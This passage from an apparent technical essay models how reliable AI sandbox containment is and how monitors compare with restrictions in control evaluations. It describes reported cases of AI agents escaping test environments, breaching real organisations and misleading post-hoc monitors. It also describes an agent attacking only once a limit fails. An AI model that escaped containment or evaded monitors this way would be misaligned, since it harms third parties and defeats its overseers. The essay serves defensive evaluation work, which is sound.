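| 10% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

A test that assumes perfect isolation gives only the top row, where the restrictions win by a third. They actually do better only if

*e* < (3% − 2%) / (40% − 2%) = 1/38, or about 2.6%

The narrower the gap between the two options, the more reliable the restrictions have to be. *e* would have to be below 0.26% if the monitor let through 2.1% of attacks, but only below 21% if it let through 10%.

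Evaluators can measure harm outside without waiting for containment to fail. They switch off the inner limit, keep the outer barrier around the experiment, and let the red team attack the stand-in servers. That leaves *e* as the only unknown in the formula.

Monitors can also break down, since the program may crash or a reviewer may ignore the alarm. If that happens 1% of the time, and harm then rises to 40%, the monitor's overall figure is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 3.4%, and the break-even value of *e* rises to 3.6%. Repeated attempts are also more likely to get past safeguards that depend on a model's judgement. On a benchmark of planted instructions, Anthropic reports that attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The monitor's 3% should therefore come from a red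 team with as many attempts as a real agent would have.

### How many trials it takes

If a limit fails with probability *e*, it survives *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To rule out a given value of *e* at 95% confidence, evaluators need enough trials without a failure to make that probability 5% or less:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 3 / *e*

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small. To support a bound of 1/38, the evaluators would need 3 × 38 = 114 trials with no failures (the exact answer is 113). They would need about 180 trials if there were one failure and about 240 if there were two. For the comparison with the better monitor, whose break-even value is 0.26%, they would need about 1,140 trials with no failures.

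A team that does 200 attacked runs may still have fewer than the hundred or so trials it needs, because runs often don't count as separate trials. If the evaluators build one sandbox and attack it 200 times, they have tested only once whether someone built it correctly. The table assumes that containment either holds in all the runs of one build or fails in all of them, and that no run reveals a failure.

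| Test | Independent trials | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs in one build | 1 | 95% |
| 20 runs in each of 10 builds | 10 | 26% |
| One run in each of 114 builds | 114 | 2.6% |
| One run in each of 200 builds | 200 | 1.5% |

Runs in the same build needn't share their fate completely, since one red-team attempt may find a weakness that another misses. If *k* runs share each build and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is ρ, the standard correction is

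effective trials = runs / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

With 20 runs in each of ten builds and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 19 trials.

Separate builds can share a cause of failure too. If one script sets up all 114 sandboxes and contains a mistake, all of them will usually have it. The evaluators would then have 114 observations of one script, which would be of little use for predicting failures in a deployment set up with a different script. It helps to vary whatever will vary in real use, such as the machines, the software versions and the people who configure the sandboxes.

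Shared configurations also change the risk an operator faces at a given *e*. Suppose there are 1,000 attacked runs and the failure rate is 2%. If failures are independent, about 20 runs escape the limits, and the side task succeeds in about 28 of the 1,000. If all the runs share one configuration, there is a 98% chance of about 20 successes and a 2% chance of about 400. The average is the same in both cases, but an operator who could recover from 28 incidents might not be able to recover from 400.

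Independent failures also have a drawback when an attack needs to succeed only once, as with the theft of a key. An agent that can tell when a limit has failed could do honest work until then and attack only once. If the probability of failure in each run, *e*, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

### A misconfiguration that nobody noticed

Real failure rates are scarce, and even a very large review of test runs may not provide one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding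 between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected.

Dividing six by 141,006 gives 0.004%. This estimates *e* × harm outside rather than *e* alone, because the six are the runs in which the isolation failed *and* the model went on to break into a real system. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs with an open connection, so *e* can't be calculated separately. If there were 20 such runs, *e* was 0.014% and the models broke into real systems in 30% of the runs where they could. If there were 1,410, *e* was 1% and they did so in 0.4% of those runs.

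Counting the open connections would have separated the two quantities. An open connection is a containment failure even in a run where the agent never uses it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly recommends that agent benchmarks cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour.

The six runs weren't independent either. Four were repeats of one evaluation and hit the same organisation. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. The same partner had built all four environments. One misunderstanding may therefore account for every case, and a single example isn't enough to estimate how often such misunderstandings happen.

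There were no known failures until the review began on 23 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connections, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to Anthropic's records in June would have counted thousands of runs without a recorded failure and concluded that *e* was tiny, but a run should count as a success only if somebody checked that the limit held.

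Checking would have taken little effort in this case. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every internet route before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A probe like the one Boundary-Bench runs in every sandbox should detect a direct connection.

Anthropic also rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation in follow-up work, and the results give some idea of how much harm outside can vary between models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. With harm inside at 2% and harm under the monitor at 3%, those figures would put the break-even failure rate at 1.3% and 3.6%. The simulation is a loose guide, because Anthropic is unsure how far the results carry over to the real internet, and the models were trying to solve a hacking exercise rather than following a red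 team's orders. Still, a blue team that changes its model should measure harm outside again.

### A flaw that nobody knew about

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 had a different cause. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but that they gained it through a previously unknown software flaw and went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

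Routine checks do little against this kind of failure. A probe before the run would have found the network limit working as designed. Building the sandbox 114 times wouldn't have helped, because each copy would have had the same flaw. Evaluators also can't get a failure rate from tests of the models' skill. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that large models reliably escape containers with common weaknesses, but that result doesn't show how often a given operator's containers have such weaknesses.

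It is therefore useful to split the failure rate in two. Let *c* be the probability that a limit isn't configured as the blue team believes, and *v* the probability that the agent defeats a correctly configured limit. Then

*e* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

Evaluators can estimate *c* from the share of sandboxes that fail their checks, plus an allowance for faults the checks miss. They have no comparable sample for estimating *v*. Both matter because their combined rate can exceed the break-even rate of 2.6% even when each is below it. For example, if *c* is 1% and *v* is 2%, the combined rate is almost 3%.

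The value of *v* also grows with the time an agent has to search. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May. A one-afternoon evaluation in April would have recorded no containment failure. If agents have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each day they search, the chance of a failure passes the break-even rate on the third day and reaches 26% after 30 days and 45% after 60.

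Operators can also raise or lower the failure rate. In Green's account, an internal team noticed suspicious activity in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July but left a known flaw unpatched, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A failure rate measured in April would have been out of date by July, even though the isolation design was much the same.

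The runs weren't independent, because the agents used shared infrastructure to exchange messages. What an agent discovered in one run could help an agent in another, so a thousand runs were closer to one long search. An evaluation that wipes each sandbox but leaves a shared server running has the same problem.

### What observation can and can't refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a general argument that more data won't remove this difficulty. People can observe that a system is insecure when they see a breach, but they can't observe that it is secure, because however long it has gone without a breach, it may still have one later.

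A single breach refutes the claim that a limit is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a limit is *necessary*. To disprove "any agent without an allowlist is insecure", someone would have to find a secure agent that has no allowlist, and nobody can observe that an agent is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't disprove the claim that longer passwords are necessary, since the account could still be broken into tomorrow.

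As a result, organisations find it easy to add precautions and hard to drop them, because a newly discovered attack is a reason to add a restriction but no observation is a reason to remove one. The list can become impossible to follow. In Herley's example, someone who follows the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The equivalent for a blue team is a set of restrictions that prevents every main task from being completed.

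Softening the claim to "this restriction improves security" doesn't by itself make it falsifiable. If a test finds no difference, a supporter can give three replies, all of which may be true. The first is that the restriction is a backup and the main defence happened to hold. Herley compares such backups to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. The other two are that attackers chose an easier route this time and that the attack is too rare for the test to detect.

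As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a restriction should make a visible difference. In the billing task, the blue team withholds the database password and also blocks the connection to the attacker's server. While the connection stays blocked, the evaluators can't test whether withholding the password improves safety, because no theft succeeds either way. They can test the claim that withholding the password will reduce thefts if the agent can reach the attacker's server. To do this, they open the connection inside the outer barrier and run the attack with and without the password. If thefts are equally common in a large enough test, the claim is wrong and the blue team can drop the restriction.

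Formal proofs face a related limit because they rest on assumptions about the attacker. Herley distinguishes two kinds. Claims that a design is sufficient rest on assumptions about what an attacker can't do, which a successful attack would prove false. The proof Sistla and colleagues offer for their file policies is of this kind, so it remains open to correction. Claims that a precaution is necessary rest on assumptions about what an attacker can do, and no observation would prove those false.

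*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful about the same asymmetry. It likens security to science as Karl Popper saw it and to mathematics as Imre Lakatos saw it, where claims improve because people find counterexamples and revise them. On this view, OpenAI's incident turned "the environment has no internet access" into the more careful "the environment has no internet access unless this software has a flaw", so the evaluators at least know what to examine next. But a blue team has to choose its restrictions before a breach shows which claims need revising.

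### Grades, expert review and ranges

Evaluators can compare limits without a failure rate by grading how strongly each one is enforced. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the file system, the network and credentials, and grades each from 0 to 4.

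| Grade | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation, which it can withdraw |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure |
| 3 | The core of the operating system, irreversibly once applied |
| 4 | Absence: the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The scheme counts data exfiltration as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. For a control evaluation, the most useful distinction is between scores of 1 and 2. A red team's agent won't cooperate, so a limit that scores 1 fails whenever it gets in the agent's way, and the blue team should set *e* to 100% for that limit.

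Above that line, the grades rank limits but don't measure how often any of them fails. TechRadar tentatively gives the network layer of OpenAI's environment a 2, enough to pass that layer's part of the exfiltration rule, but the layer failed. The grades also apply to a limit's design, so they may not reflect a faulty installation. A machine designed to have no network connection would earn a 4 even if someone had left it plugged into one. Most of the scheme's scores for 26 real products came from documentation rather than testing, although the project supplies a probe that could check them.

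Expert reviewers can inspect the installation itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites the Anthropic incidents, suggests that evaluators working inside a developer could examine its sandboxes, file restrictions, egress rules and credentials. They could also examine how the developer approves requests for more access, because restrictions can loosen gradually after the test. Such reviewers might have asked whether the machines at Irregular were really offline.

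Reviewers' estimates of how likely a failure is deserve less trust than their list of faults. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer security experts who disagreed widely about the importance of common advice to users. Evaluators can measure how well a review team finds faults by planting some in a few of the sandboxes. If the reviewers find 18 of 20, and planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, the review would reduce a misconfiguration rate of 5% to about 0.5%. It is doubtful that planted faults are as hard to find, since people tend to plant the kinds they already know.

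Since neither method produces a dependable number, the evaluators can report the result for a range of failure rates. If they think *e* is between 0.5% and 2%, harm with the restrictions is between 2.2% and 2.8%, which is lower than with the monitor across the whole range. If they think *e* is between 1% and 10%, harm with the restrictions is between 2.4% and 5.8%, and either option could do less harm. They would then choose the monitor under Brown and Cox's rule of picking the option with the least bad worst case. The range should be wider for parts that the operator built itself, like the proxy that failed in Anthropic's products.

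A range is safer than a best guess because a small chance of a high failure rate can account for most of the average. Suppose the evaluators are 90% sure that *e* is 0.5% but think there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 20%. Their average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%, which is almost five times the likely value and only just below the break-even rate.

### Testing a backup by removing what it backs up

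Noyan's permission system shows how a useful backup can appear to add nothing in an ordinary test. Besides role limits and the classifier that reads each task, the system has a third layer of three fixed rules. If an agent can read the database, one rule removes its permission to make web requests, except in the data department, where company policy allows both. With all three layers on, the rules had no effect on the test tasks because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination.

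Noyan then removed the classifier, so that every agent got its department's full list of permissions. In this condition the rules did have an effect.

| Department | Exposure removed by the rules | Legitimate tasks blocked by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Customer Success, Finance, and Legal | 0% | None |

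The last three departments' lists contain no forbidden combinations, so the rules had nothing to remove. Noyan concludes that measuring a backup layer by what it adds to a working system undervalues it, and that evaluators should remove the layers in front of it and measure again. Testing without the classifier applies Herley's stated condition, because it simulates the failure the backup is meant for.

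Removing a layer shows how well the backup works, but not how often it will be needed. If the classifier fails on 1% of tasks, the rules cut an engineering agent's exposure by 11.5% on those tasks and have no effect on the rest. The work lost to the rules shrinks in the same proportion. A rule layer that loses too much work to be the main defence could therefore still be worth using as a backup.

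Work was also lost because Noyan's rules took permissions away before the task started. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. A check when an agent tried to use the second permission would let those tasks finish, although Noyan hasn't tested one. That check would have to work while the agent was running, so it would have its own failure rate. The exposure figures describe each department's full list of permissions rather than individual tasks, and, as in Noyan's other tests, nobody attacked the system.

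For the billing task, evaluators using the same method would run the red team with the connection open and the password withheld, then with the connection blocked and the password supplied, then with neither limit. If each limit fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.04% of runs. If one set-up script loads both limits and fails 2% of the time, the second limit adds almost no protection. The evaluators can find out which case they have only by examining how the limits load.

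### Scoring restrictions and a monitor together

Most operators will use both restrictions and a monitor, so the blue team needs a score for the combination. The formula stays the same, but harm inside and harm outside must both be measured with the monitor on. Multiplying the separate scores would assume that the monitor works equally well in every condition. The table shows how much the combined score depends on that assumption when *e* is 5%. In the open environment, the monitor reduces harm from 40% to 3%, so it misses 7.5% of attacks that would otherwise succeed.

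| Arrangement | Harm while limits hold | Harm after they fail | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions alone | 2% | 40% | 3.90% |
| Monitor alone, open environment | No limits | 3% | 3.00% |
| Both, monitor equally good throughout | 0.15% | 3% | 0.29% |
| Both, monitor misses half of attacks after a failure | 0.15% | 20% | 1.14% |
| Both, monitor can't see inside the isolation | 2% | 3% | 2.05% |
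| Both, monitor blind throughout | 2% | 40% | 3.90% |

At best, the combination is about ten times safer than either safeguard alone. At worst, the monitor contributes nothing.

The fourth row can occur in practice because the event that defeats the restrictions can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents through several monitors. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, caught two of them but missed the most serious, in which Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were a simulation. That reasoning led the monitor to classify the behaviour as harming nobody. A monitor that assumes the isolation holds is least reliable when the isolation has failed. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would also have blocked two of the three incidents, and Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Three incidents are too few to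 give a detection rate, and Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find.

Isolation can also produce the case in the fifth row, because security software can't see inside the virtual machine around Anthropic's desktop agent. Logs may not reveal a theft either. Anthropic warns that if planted text steers an agent into sending data out through a permitted service, the log shows an ordinary, authorised request. Its coding and desktop agents therefore route tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them. Such a proxy helps a monitor check what crosses the boundary, but not detect a fault that the agent writes into a file inside the boundary.

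The blue team therefore can't apply a monitor's error curve from the open environment to a restricted one. The evaluators have to collect honest and harmful runs again inside each restriction set, and give the monitor only the records it would have in real use, with the same delay. They should also measure how long an alarm takes to reach someone who can act on it, which TechRadar identifies as a gap in the sandbox grades. If administrators collect logs once an hour, a monitor that reads them could still interrupt a theft of model weights that takes 1,000 days, but a 32-byte key would be stolen before the first log arrived.
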